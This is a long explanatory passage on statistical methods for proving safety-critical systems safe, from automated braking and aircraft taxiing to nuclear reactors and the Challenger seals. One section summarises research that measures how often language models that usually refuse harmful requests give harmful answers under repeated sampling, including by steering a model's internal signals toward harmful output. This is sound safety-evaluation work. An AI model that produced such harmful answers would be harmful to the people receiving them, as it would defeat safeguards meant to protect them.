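An engineer who is already 95% confident needs no tests, so most of the assurance in the lower rows comes from the prior. The original 100 low-sun cases would raise 90% confidence to only 90.9%, even if none failed.

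The prior confidence must therefore concern low sun, and engineers need evidence for it. If they take it from the benchmark score, they assume that good average performance carries over to low sun, which is what they set out to test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Few companies have such a record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and under it eight successful products in a row would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. Someone would also have to show that each of the eight met its goal, which is the same problem engineers face with the new system.

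A single failure can undo much of the benefit of prior confidence. The least favourable prior must allow for the possibility that the engineers were confident in a nearly perfect system, and one failure is strong evidence against that. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a company that wants to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles and has had one death. With 90% prior confidence in its goal, the company would need 3.9 billion miles. A common alternative, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, would require 1.15 billion.

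The method also cannot support a claim that the system is better than its design goal, however long the test runs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for the confidence calculation can be optimistic if engineers reuse it to calculate the expected failure rate. They have also extended the method to cars that move to a new city or receive new software, which requires a further belief about how the old and new settings compare.

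Incomplete records can cause similar problems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Its log might count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They show that even a cautious analysis of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

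### Testing hard cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by choosing difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. Let *p(x)* be the probability of case *x* in use and *q(x)* its probability in the test. Each failure counts in proportion to the ratio of the two:

*estimated failure rate = average over all test cases of [1 for a failure or 0 for a success] × p(x) ÷ q(x)*

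For example, suppose the sun is within two degrees of the horizon in 1% of low-sun encounters. The braking system fails in 10% of those and never in the rest, so its low-sun failure rate is 0.1%. To estimate this rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about 96,000 randomly chosen low-sun encounters. They would need only about 1,800 if half of the tests had the sun within two degrees of the horizon. Each failure in that half would then count as 0.02 of a failure (0.01 ÷ 0.5), because these encounters would be 50 times as common in the tests as on the road.

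Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used this method to simulate human drivers cutting in front of an automated car. From 403,581 lane changes recorded on real roads, they selected those in which the gap between the cars was closing, and fitted probability distributions to the size of the gap and the time left before a collision. They then altered the distributions to produce riskier manoeuvres, using a computer to search for the most efficient alteration, and reweighted the results.

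The simulations needed 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving than ordinary ones, so 1,000 simulated miles provided as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) gives a wider range of 300 to 100,000 times for this approach. Even a 300-fold reduction would cut 275 million miles to less than a million.

A model of how often each situation occurs takes the place of the missing tests. In the braking example, suppose the sun is that low in 5% of the fleet's low-sun encounters, not 1%. The true failure rate would then be 0.5%, but the 1,800 tests would still give an estimate of about 0.1%. More tests would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. The lane-change study has the same weakness, because the most dangerous manoeuvres are in the tails of the fitted distributions, where recordings are fewest. Its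 model also keeps the other car's speed constant during the lane change.

The method can also miss failures that engineers did not expect. Suppose the braking system also fails in 0.2% of low-sun encounters at higher sun angles, which makes its true low-sun failure rate about 0.3%. Half of the 1,800 tests cover those angles, but there is about a one in six chance that none of those 900 will produce a failure. The estimate would then be about 0.1%, the same as if the tests had left out the higher angles.

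*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying importance sampling to traffic environments with many other road users. An independent assessor would make dangerous behaviour by those road users more common and then calculate the car's crash rate in normal traffic. This requires a realistic model of how people drive and react to the car. The result is an average over the whole operational design domain, so an assessor who wants the low-sun rate must reweight the low-sun cases separately.

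Liu and colleagues combine this with a test of basic driving skills, partly because one study found that more than 90% of driverless car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a reason to test ordinary driving as well as rare cases, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, their crash rate would be about 11 times the rate in ordinary conditions.

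Importance sampling can avoid part of the modelling problem when engineers can calculate *p(x)* exactly. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give, so engineers don't have to estimate *p(x)* from recordings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to measure how often models that usually refuse a harmful request will answer it.

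They first showed that testing each request once is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To find such answers with fewer samples, the team altered the model's internal signals to make harmful responses more likely. They mixed this unsafe version with the original so that the mixed version could still produce every response the original could. They then weighted each harmful response by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and mixed versions. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A probability of about one in 10,000 could be estimated from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

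This works for one exact request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is poor evidence about similar ones. A developer also still needs to know which requests users will make. The results also depend on which answers another program classifies as harmful.

### Extrapolating from near failures

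Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. It can sometimes estimate how often a system will fail from cases in which it nearly failed. This requires measuring how close each case came to failure, because a record of only successes and failures gives nothing to extrapolate from.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to appear in a developer's tests. A developer might test 1,000 requests before release and then receive 100,000 from users. The team measured each test request's probability of producing a harmful response, even when it was tiny, and used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among the larger number of user requests.

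Suppose one test request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. At one request in 100,000, the exponent would be about 1.8, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore produce a harmful response about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst request in the test.

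In practice, the team fitted a straight line to the ten highest results. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assumed that for high scores:

*ln(fraction of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b*

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Extreme-value theory partly supports this, because the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes, one of which produces a straight line.

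The team tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results, not just the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

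Forecasts like these could warn a developer that a safeguard will fail at scale, but they are too imprecise to show that a risk is below a strict limit. In the example above, if the highest test result had been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been about 18% instead of 1.7%. Fitting the line to ten results reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts still depend on which requests were sampled.

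The method replaces the missing tests with the assumption that the trend continues beyond the data. The sample may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. The test requests must also come from the same population as the later requests, and the team did not study cases where the populations differ. Users who search for weaknesses, or who use the model for a new purpose, could produce failures that no trend in the earlier requests would predict. The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold, which falls far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive.

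For the braking system, engineers could measure the distance between the stopped car and the obstacle. If the gap shrinks steadily as the road gets wetter, the smallest gaps may be a good guide to how often the car will hit the obstacle. But in low sun, the car could stop eight metres short in every encounter until glare blinds the camera and the car does not brake. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some measurable stress. If that is how the system fails in low sun, the gaps from successful stops contain no information about how often the camera will miss an obstacle.

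## What a safety margin is and when population data can set it

A count of successful stops does not show how close the car came to hitting anything. Two braking systems may both stop in time in all 1,000 test encounters, one with ten metres to spare and the other with ten centimetres. The first has the larger safety margin and is more likely to stop in time on a road slightly wetter than those in the test.

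Engineers often set margins using statistics from large populations, such as thousands of metal specimens or dozens of simulated accidents. This works when the data come from the conditions the system must operate in, or when engineers know how to correct for differences between the two.

### Capability minus demand

A safety margin is the distance between what a situation demands of a system and what engineers can rely on the system to deliver there:

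*margin = capability − demand*

A safety margin is a system's capability minus the demand on it, with both measured in the same physical unit, such as metres, degrees or newtons. For a braking system, the capability is the distance at which it detects an obstacle, and the demand is the distance the car needs to stop. If the margin is negative, the car hits the obstacle.

A success rate measures how often the margin was positive, but not how large it was. A confidence level describes the strength of the evidence. If engineers ask for 99% confidence instead of 95%, they have to claim a shorter detection range from the same tests, although the car has not changed.

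A safety factor is a multiplier that engineers apply to the demand. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) applies it to the limit load, the greatest load that engineers expect a structure to experience in service. NASA's "margin of safety" is the relative surplus that remains after the factor:

*margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × safety factor) − 1*

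Suppose a strut can carry 180 kilonewtons, its limit load is 100 kilonewtons and the safety factor is 1.5. The margin of safety is 0.2, or 20%. The strut can carry 80 kilonewtons more than its limit load. The safety factor requires 50 of those, and the other 30 are surplus.

The safety factor allows for loads that engineers did not foresee. A NASA presentation explains that the usual factor of 1.5 applies to external loads, while material strength has its own statistical criteria. According to Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, each margin applies to one load condition, one location on a part and one way of failing. A wing may have plenty of margin in a steep turn and almost none in a hard landing, so an average of the two would not show whether it will break.

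### The weakest of 299 specimens

Two bars of the same alloy rarely break at the same load, so designers need a strength that nearly all bars exceed. Many aerospace engineers look up this strength in the handbook described in Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024). The handbook's T99 value is a tolerance bound, a limit that a stated share of a population meets with a stated confidence. At least 99% of the metal is stronger than its T99 value, with 95% confidence. The T90 value is the equivalent bound for 90% of the metal.

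The US rule for large airplanes, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), requires the 99% level where the failure of a single member would destroy the integrity of a component. It allows 90% where other members could safely take over the load.

The simplest way to find a T99 value is to test 299 randomly chosen specimens and take the strength of the weakest. Let *x* be the strength that exactly 99% of the metal exceeds. *x* is unknown, but each specimen has a 99% chance of being stronger than it. The weakest of *n* specimens overestimates *x* only if all *n* are stronger than *x*, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. Engineers want this to happen at most 5% of the time, so 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 299 specimens. The same calculation gives the number of tests needed in a run without a failure, but the result there is a failure rate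 instead of a strength. For the 90% level, 29 specimens are enough.

This method works for any distribution of strengths. According to *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015), the handbook accepts as few as 100 tests if the results fit one of two standard families of curves. Using 100 tests instead of 299 requires assuming that the curve also describes the weakest metal.

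The specimens must also represent the metal that manufacturers will buy. The handbook requires samples from ten heats, which are separate batches of molten metal, and ten production lots. Rubadue notes that strength often varies significantly between producers. If all 299 specimens came from one plate, the result would be a poor bound for the alloy, even though it would be a good one for that plate.

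### Separate bounds for heat and moisture

The airplane rule requires manufacturers to consider temperature and moisture wherever they significantly affect a material. *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 T650 3K PW Fabric RC 37% Material Allowables* (Castillo, 2025) reports separate results for a carbon-fibre composite in each condition. The table shows how well the composite's layers resist sliding apart, in thousands of pounds per square inch.

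| Condition | Average strength | Strength that 90% exceed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 12.13 | 11.46 |
| 180°F, wet | 7.59 | 6.69 |
| 225°F, wet | 5.78 | 5.09 |
| 250°F, wet | 4.74 | 4.18 |

The bound at 75°F is correct for that temperature, but a designer who used it for a part that gets wet and reaches 250°F would assume a strength 2.4 times the material's average under those conditions.

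Engineers can still share some information between conditions. They calculate each condition's bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from that condition's own average. If statistical tests find similar relative variation in several conditions, engineers can combine data from those conditions to estimate the standard deviation. Because the averages stay separate, strong results in one condition cannot hide weak results in another.

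Castillo also describes a correction for unrepresentative samples. Manufacturers usually make the test material within two or three weeks, so it varies less than material from years of production. If the measured standard deviation is below 4% of the average, engineers can raise it to 6%, which lowers the bound. They can remove this correction after testing roughly 8 to 15 production batches.

### The hottest of 59 simulated accidents

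Nuclear engineers cannot measure a sample of real reactor accidents, so they simulate them. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up. The US regulation, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.

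The simulated temperature depends on many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly heat passes from the fuel to the water. Engineers draw a random value for each input, run the simulation, record the highest temperature and repeat. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the usual requirement that the temperature must stay below 1,200°C with a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence level of at least 95%.

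The number of runs comes from Wilks's formula, which German safety researchers introduced to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*. If *γ* is the share of outcomes to cover and *β* is the confidence, the number of runs *n* must satisfy:

*1 − γⁿ ≥ β*

The reasoning is the same as for metal, with the hottest run in place of the weakest specimen. Covering 95% of the simulated outcomes with 95% confidence takes at least 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit, and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. If the hottest of 59 runs reaches 1,050°C, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the margin is at least 150°C in 95% of the simulated outcomes.

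The formula assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and it covers only the accidents that engineers simulate. The US regulation therefore requires them to calculate enough accidents, of different sizes and in different locations, to be sure of including the most severe. If they instead sampled 59 random days from a reactor's life, they would almost certainly find no broken pipe, and the highest temperature on those days would not show how hot the reactor could get after a pipe broke.

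Even when all 59 runs simulate the right accident, the bound they produce depends heavily on chance. In *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) drew 1,000 sets of 59 values from a known distribution whose 95th percentile was about 28. The highest value in a set ranged from 22 to 132. Two teams following the same procedure could therefore report very different margins for the same reactor.

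Most of these bounds are too cautious. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) report that Wilks' formula overestimated the 95th percentile of a normal distribution by about 41%. Engineers can reduce both problems by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result, such as the second-hottest of 93 runs, which also gives 95% coverage with 95% confidence. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019) discusses when analysts may need such a result.

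The method can also miss a small group of dangerous outcomes. Pál and Makai propose testing it on a system that breaks the safety limit in 1% of its possible states. Fifty-nine random runs would miss all of those states about 55% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which leaves up to 5% of outcomes uncovered and does not limit their temperature.

### Stopping distance in low sun

Suppose a car with an automated braking system approaches an obstacle on a wet road at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the system detects the obstacle and then slow the car by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

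*speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 6.9 + 24.1 = 31 metres*

The engineers measure the detection range in a random sample of encounters from all operating conditions. They find with 95% confidence that the range is at least 60 metres in 99% of encounters, which suggests a margin of 29 metres. They then stage 299 encounters in low sun on wet roads, where the shortest range is 38 metres and the margin is 7 metres.

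Both bounds can be correct. The pooled bound allows 1% of all encounters, or 1,000 in every 100,000, to have a range below 60 metres. Low sun on wet roads makes up 0.1% of encounters, or 100 in every 100,000. Even if the range were below 60 metres in every one of these, they would account for only a tenth of the 1,000 allowed. If the pooled sample had 299 encounters, there is also a 74% chance that it contained no low-sun cases.

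To cover 99% of low-sun encounters using pooled data alone, engineers would need a bound that at most one in 100,000 of all encounters falls below (0.001 × 0.01). They would need to use the shortest range from about 300,000 random encounters, instead of 299 staged low-sun ones. The larger sample would include about 300 low-sun cases, so the bound would probably still be about 38 metres or less.

The difference between the two bounds affects how fast the car may travel:

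| Speed | Stopping distance | Margin with the pooled bound | Margin with the low-sun bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 31 m | 29 m | 7 m |
| 60 km/h | 43 m | 17 m | −5 m |
| 70 km/h | 57 m | 3 m | −19 m |

The margin reaches zero at 72 km/h with the pooled bound and at about 56 km/h with the low-sun bound. If a car travelling at 72 km/h detected an obstacle 38 metres ahead, it would slow only to about 48 km/h before hitting it.

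The demand, here the stopping distance, also needs a bound for the same condition. If a slippery road reduces the car's deceleration from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and the 7-metre margin disappears. Suppose at most 1% of low-sun encounters have a detection range below 38 metres and at most 1% require more than 31 metres to stop. Then the car could fail to stop in time in at most 2% of them, whether or not the two problems tend to occur together.

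A margin based on 99% of cases may be too weak. If the company needs a failure rate below 0.1% in low sun, it must test more cases, justify a curve that describes the shortest detection ranges, or add a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 on the stopping distance would require a detection range of 47 metres. The low-sun bound is shorter than that, so the car would have to drive more slowly.

Engineers could make some use of the pooled data if they knew how much low sun shortens the detection range. For example, if they had good evidence that low sun never shortens the range by more than 40%, they could reduce a bound of 60 metres to 36. They would need low-sun tests to establish the 40% limit. This method would also fail if glare sometimes blinded the camera completely, because the range in those encounters would be close to zero.

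### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, where two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to form a seal. Shuttles had completed 24 successful flights before that launch, according to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

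Even if conditions had been the same on every flight, 24 successes would have shown with 95% confidence only that the chance of losing a shuttle was below about 12%. But Challenger's joints were predicted to be at 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (about 12°C).

NASA officials had also claimed a margin for the seals. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said the seal had "a safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report.

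Feynman compared the seal to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that the joint was not working as they expected.

The claim also assumed that the next flight would erode the seal only as deeply as past flights had. Feynman argued that nobody understood why erosion varied between flights and joints, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep. NASA predicted the depth with a formula fitted to past data, but some data points were twice as high as the curve. That error alone made erosion to two-thirds of the radius plausible.

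Feynman found that safety factors had also shrunk in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it would certify. Two successes show with 95% confidence only that at least about 22% of engines would last that long, so the factor of two provided much of the protection. Engineers later limited some turbine blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, although inspectors had already found cracks in a blade that had run that long.

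In the seal data, erosion varied strongly with temperature. An appendix to the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* analyses 23 flights, each with six of these joints. Hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring in 7 of the 138 joints, or 5%. Five of those were among the 24 joints on the four launches below 65°F, and two were among the 114 on warmer launches.

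The appendix fits a curve for the probability *p* that a primary O-ring erodes at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit:

*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t*

The fitted risk of erosion is about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. An engineer who applied the pooled rate of 5% to Challenger, which launched at 31°F, would have underestimated that risk by a factor of 19.

Erosion did not always lead to a leak, and a disaster also required the secondary O-ring to fail. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Hoadley was on the committee that wrote the Council's report, so the two analyses are not independent.

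One reply is that these estimates benefit from hindsight, because analysts knew after the accident that temperature was the variable to examine. They also had to extend the curve 22°F below the coldest previous launch. The National Research Council acknowledges that this extrapolation adds considerable uncertainty, and its 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F runs from 50% to 100%. No secondary O-ring had failed before Challenger, so analysts had no past failures from which to estimate the probability of that last step.

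The analysis used only flights, but the Council's data also include three ground firings, at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F, with no recorded O-ring damage. The curve gives each O-ring a 49–82% chance of eroding at those temperatures, so either the ground firings differed from launches in some important way, or the curve rises too steeply in the cold.

The curve could also be too optimistic, because a new cause of failure can appear below freezing. According to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives, seven inches of rain fell while Challenger was on the launch pad. Tests after the accident confirmed that water in the joint would have frozen and that the ice could have pushed the secondary O-ring out of position. No launch above 53°F could have provided data on this ice.

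These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 13%, but they do not support the claim that the seals had an adequate margin. NASA had no lower bound on how well the joint would seal at 31°F, and it had warnings that the cold would make the seal worse. Physics Today reported that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found that O-rings lost resilience as they got colder. The night before the launch, a Thiokol engineer gave NASA a chart that listed slower sealing at low temperatures as a concern.

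### Margins for learned systems

A learned component can have an ordinary safety margin if engineers can measure its performance in the same unit as the demand. Detection range qualifies because stopping distance is also measured in metres. Other measures need more interpretation.

Many detectors give each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if the score exceeds a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian scores 0.9 in ordinary light, the difference is 0.4. Engineers can treat this difference as a margin only if they know how far low sun can reduce the score. If low sun can reduce it by 0.3, the remaining margin is 0.1. If glare hides the pedestrian, the score may fall to zero, however high it was in ordinary light.

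Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would leave more room for such losses, but the car would also brake more often for shadows and reflections, and a driver behind might then hit it. A threshold therefore involves at least two margins, one against missed pedestrians and one against false alarms, and moving it increases one and reduces the other.

Another measure is how much an input can change without changing the output. For some image classifiers, engineers can prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to, say, 3% would not alter the answer for a particular image. The demand is the change that the operating condition causes. Direct sun can turn a large part of an image white, changing many pixels by far more than 3%, so the proof provides no margin against glare even if it holds for every image in the test.

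Language models often have no scale for measuring distance from a limit, though the task sometimes provides one. In the circuit-board test by Yang, Wang and Liu, the scale is voltage, and Gemma-3-12B was less accurate when the voltage was close to one of the board's limits than when it was well within them. A company could use this pattern to set a margin in volts and send any operation within that margin of a limit to a human engineer.

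The scenarios with a missing fact have no comparable distance. The model either reports that the board's voltage limit is missing or answers without it. Engineers can measure how often it reports the gap, but not how close it came to doing so when it didn't. They could instead have a separate program check that the request contains every required value before the model answers.

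## Hazard analysis and the safety case

A safety margin protects only against demands that engineers have identified. Before they could set a margin for stopping in low sun, someone had to realise that low sun might shorten the camera's detection range. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such dangers and the conditions that cause them. It helps engineers choose which tests to run, and a safety case then combines the results into an argument that the system is safe enough.

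### From a hazard to a tolerable failure rate

Engineers first name each hazard at the level of the whole car. For the braking system, the main hazard is that the car approaches an obstacle without braking hard enough to stop. A camera missing a pedestrian is only one possible cause. A slow decision or a worn brake could create the same hazard, and a radar might prevent it even when the camera fails. Hard braking on a clear road, with another vehicle close behind, is a separate hazard.

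They then rate how severe the harm could be and how often the car is exposed to the situation. Severity is high because hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h can be fatal, and exposure is low because only 0.1% of encounters happen in low sun on wet roads. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics, combines these two ratings with a third for how easily people could still avoid the harm. A low exposure rating reduces the rigour that the standard requires, which makes sense for ranking hazards by total harm but does not make any single encounter in low sun safer.

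The same problem affects the tolerable failure rate. Suppose the company accepts an overall failure rate of 0.2% and lets low sun on wet roads account for a tenth of it. That allows 20 failures in 100,000 encounters. Only 100 of those encounters involve low sun, so the system could fail in 20% of them and stay within its allowance. The delivery fleet meets low sun in 5% of its encounters, so the same allowance would let the system fail in only 0.4% of the fleet's low-sun encounters.

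Few people would accept a car that fails to stop for one pedestrian in five at sunset. The company therefore also needs a direct limit on the failure rate in each specific condition. For sunset, it might base the limit on how often careful human drivers fail in the same glare. A limit of 0.1% would be stricter than the allowance for either ordinary cars or the fleet.

### Finding the causes

A fault tree starts with the hazard and works backwards through its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the event above them, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. In the braking example, the car fails to brake in time if the sensors miss the obstacle, the software makes a wrong decision or the brakes fail. The sensors miss the obstacle only if the camera and the radar both miss it.

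Engineers can use the tree to divide the 0.1% limit. When failures are rare, the probabilities at an "or" gate roughly add up, so the brakes might get 0.01%, the decision software 0.01% and the sensors 0.08%. At an "and" gate, engineers multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. If the radar misses 4% of obstacles in low sun, the camera can miss up to 2% without the sensors exceeding their share, because 4% of 2% is 0.08%.

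The camera and radar may both miss the same obstacles, such as a small child who is hard to see against glare and reflects little radar. If the radar misses 40% of the obstacles that the camera misses, the limit on the camera's miss rate falls from 2% to 0.2%.

Fault trees work best for parts that break, but in low sun the camera may work as designed and still not detect the pedestrian. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous response. The triggering condition exposes a limitation the system already had, such as a camera's inability to handle very bright and very dark areas in one image.

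A triggering condition can be narrower than an operating condition. Of all the cars on a wet road in low sun, only those facing the sun meet the triggering condition.

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control. Engineers list each command the system can give and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

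| Problem with the braking command | Example in low sun |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it when needed | Glare hides a pedestrian, and the car does not brake |
| The system gives it when it causes a hazard | The car brakes for a reflection, with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car recognises the pedestrian half a second late |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car loses sight of the pedestrian while braking and releases the brakes |

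Engineers then ask why the system might behave in each of these ways. The last row includes a possible danger that tests of detection range would miss, because the car detects the pedestrian in time but later loses track of them. STPA also covers the people involved. If the system hands control to the driver when glare blinds the camera, the sun may be dazzling the driver too. STPA does not produce probabilities, so engineers still need a fault tree or tests to find out how often each problem occurs.

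### From a system target to a score for the model

Once a learned component has its share of the tolerable rate, engineers must translate it into something they can measure on the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots when they approach a restricted area. It can also apply the brakes, but the analysis covers only the warning.

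The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the system is a second layer of protection and a failure counts as "minor". The tolerable rate for minor failures is one in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system allocated a share of four in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. Adjusted for flight length and the number of signs on a typical flight, the limit is two in 10,000 per taxi operation.

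At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves it about 1.2 seconds to confirm a sign while the pilot can still stop in time. It examines 12 images in that period and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six, so it misses the sign only if it fails in seven or more.

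If *p* is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and misses in different images are independent, then:

*probability of missing the sign = sum over m = 7 to 12 of [ways to choose m of 12 images] × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ*

This probability reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave some room. At that rate, the formula gives a probability of about five in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. A model that finds the sign in only 90% of images could therefore be good enough for a system that must find 99.98% of signs.

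The test set has to be large enough to tell 10% from 12.4%. Pai allows the measured rate to differ from the true rate by up to 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between those figures, and accepts a 0.1% chance of a larger error. If *e* is the permitted error and *d* is the chance of exceeding it, the number of images is:

*n = ln(2 ÷ d) ÷ (2e²)*

The result is 26,393 independent images, drawn from a representative sample of the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi.

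The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, because glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the others. Pai acknowledges this but argues that it is acceptable to assume independence when setting the requirements, as long as engineers do not rely on that assumption when they verify the finished system.

That caveat can matter a lot. Suppose 1% of signs have the sun low behind them, and the model misses those signs in 90% of images and other signs in about 9.2%. Its average miss rate is 10%, which meets the image requirement. But it will miss nearly every sign in low sun, or about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit.

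Testing whole approaches to signs, instead of single images, would reveal the problem. By the rule of three, about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the system meets its limit. Low sun would still need its own limit and tests.

The analysis also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Pai says the requirements are too optimistic until they account for such errors.

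### Choosing tests and writing the safety case

For the car, the engineers now have a list of triggering conditions and can choose a test for each:

| Triggering condition | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead on a wet road | The camera misses a pedestrian | Staged encounters at several sun angles, with dummies in light and dark clothing |
| Glare that begins during braking | The car releases the brakes early | Staged encounters in which the car turns towards the sun after it detects the dummy |
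| A bright reflection on a clear road | The car brakes for nothing | Drives over wet roads with no obstacle ahead |
| Glare that blinds the camera completely | A dazzled driver takes over too late | Simulator trials with drivers who face the same light |

The fault tree affects how many tests the engineers need. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses at most 2% of obstacles in low sun, they need 149 cases without a miss. For a limit of 0.2%, they need 1,497. Assuming that camera and radar failures are independent cuts the camera tests by about nine-tenths. The engineers then need evidence for that assumption, which they can look for by checking how often the radar detects obstacles that the camera misses. Testing the complete car avoids the assumption but takes 2,995 cases for the 0.1% limit.

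A short safety case for low sun might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In low sun on wet roads, at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to stop in time in at most one encounter in 1,000 |
| Context | Passenger cars with the tested camera, radar and software |
| Argument | The engineers have found the main triggering conditions, the complete car meets the limit when it encounters them, and it slows to 50 km/h whenever the sun is low |
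| Evidence | Records of the hazard analysis; 2,995 independent staged encounters without a failure; measured detection ranges; tests of the function that recognises low sun |
| Assumptions | The staged encounters resemble those on real roads; no important triggering condition is missing; no later software update makes the car worse |

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that these diagrams break each goal into smaller goals until evidence can support them directly. The diagrams also show the context and assumptions on which each goal depends, so a critic can see which step to dispute.

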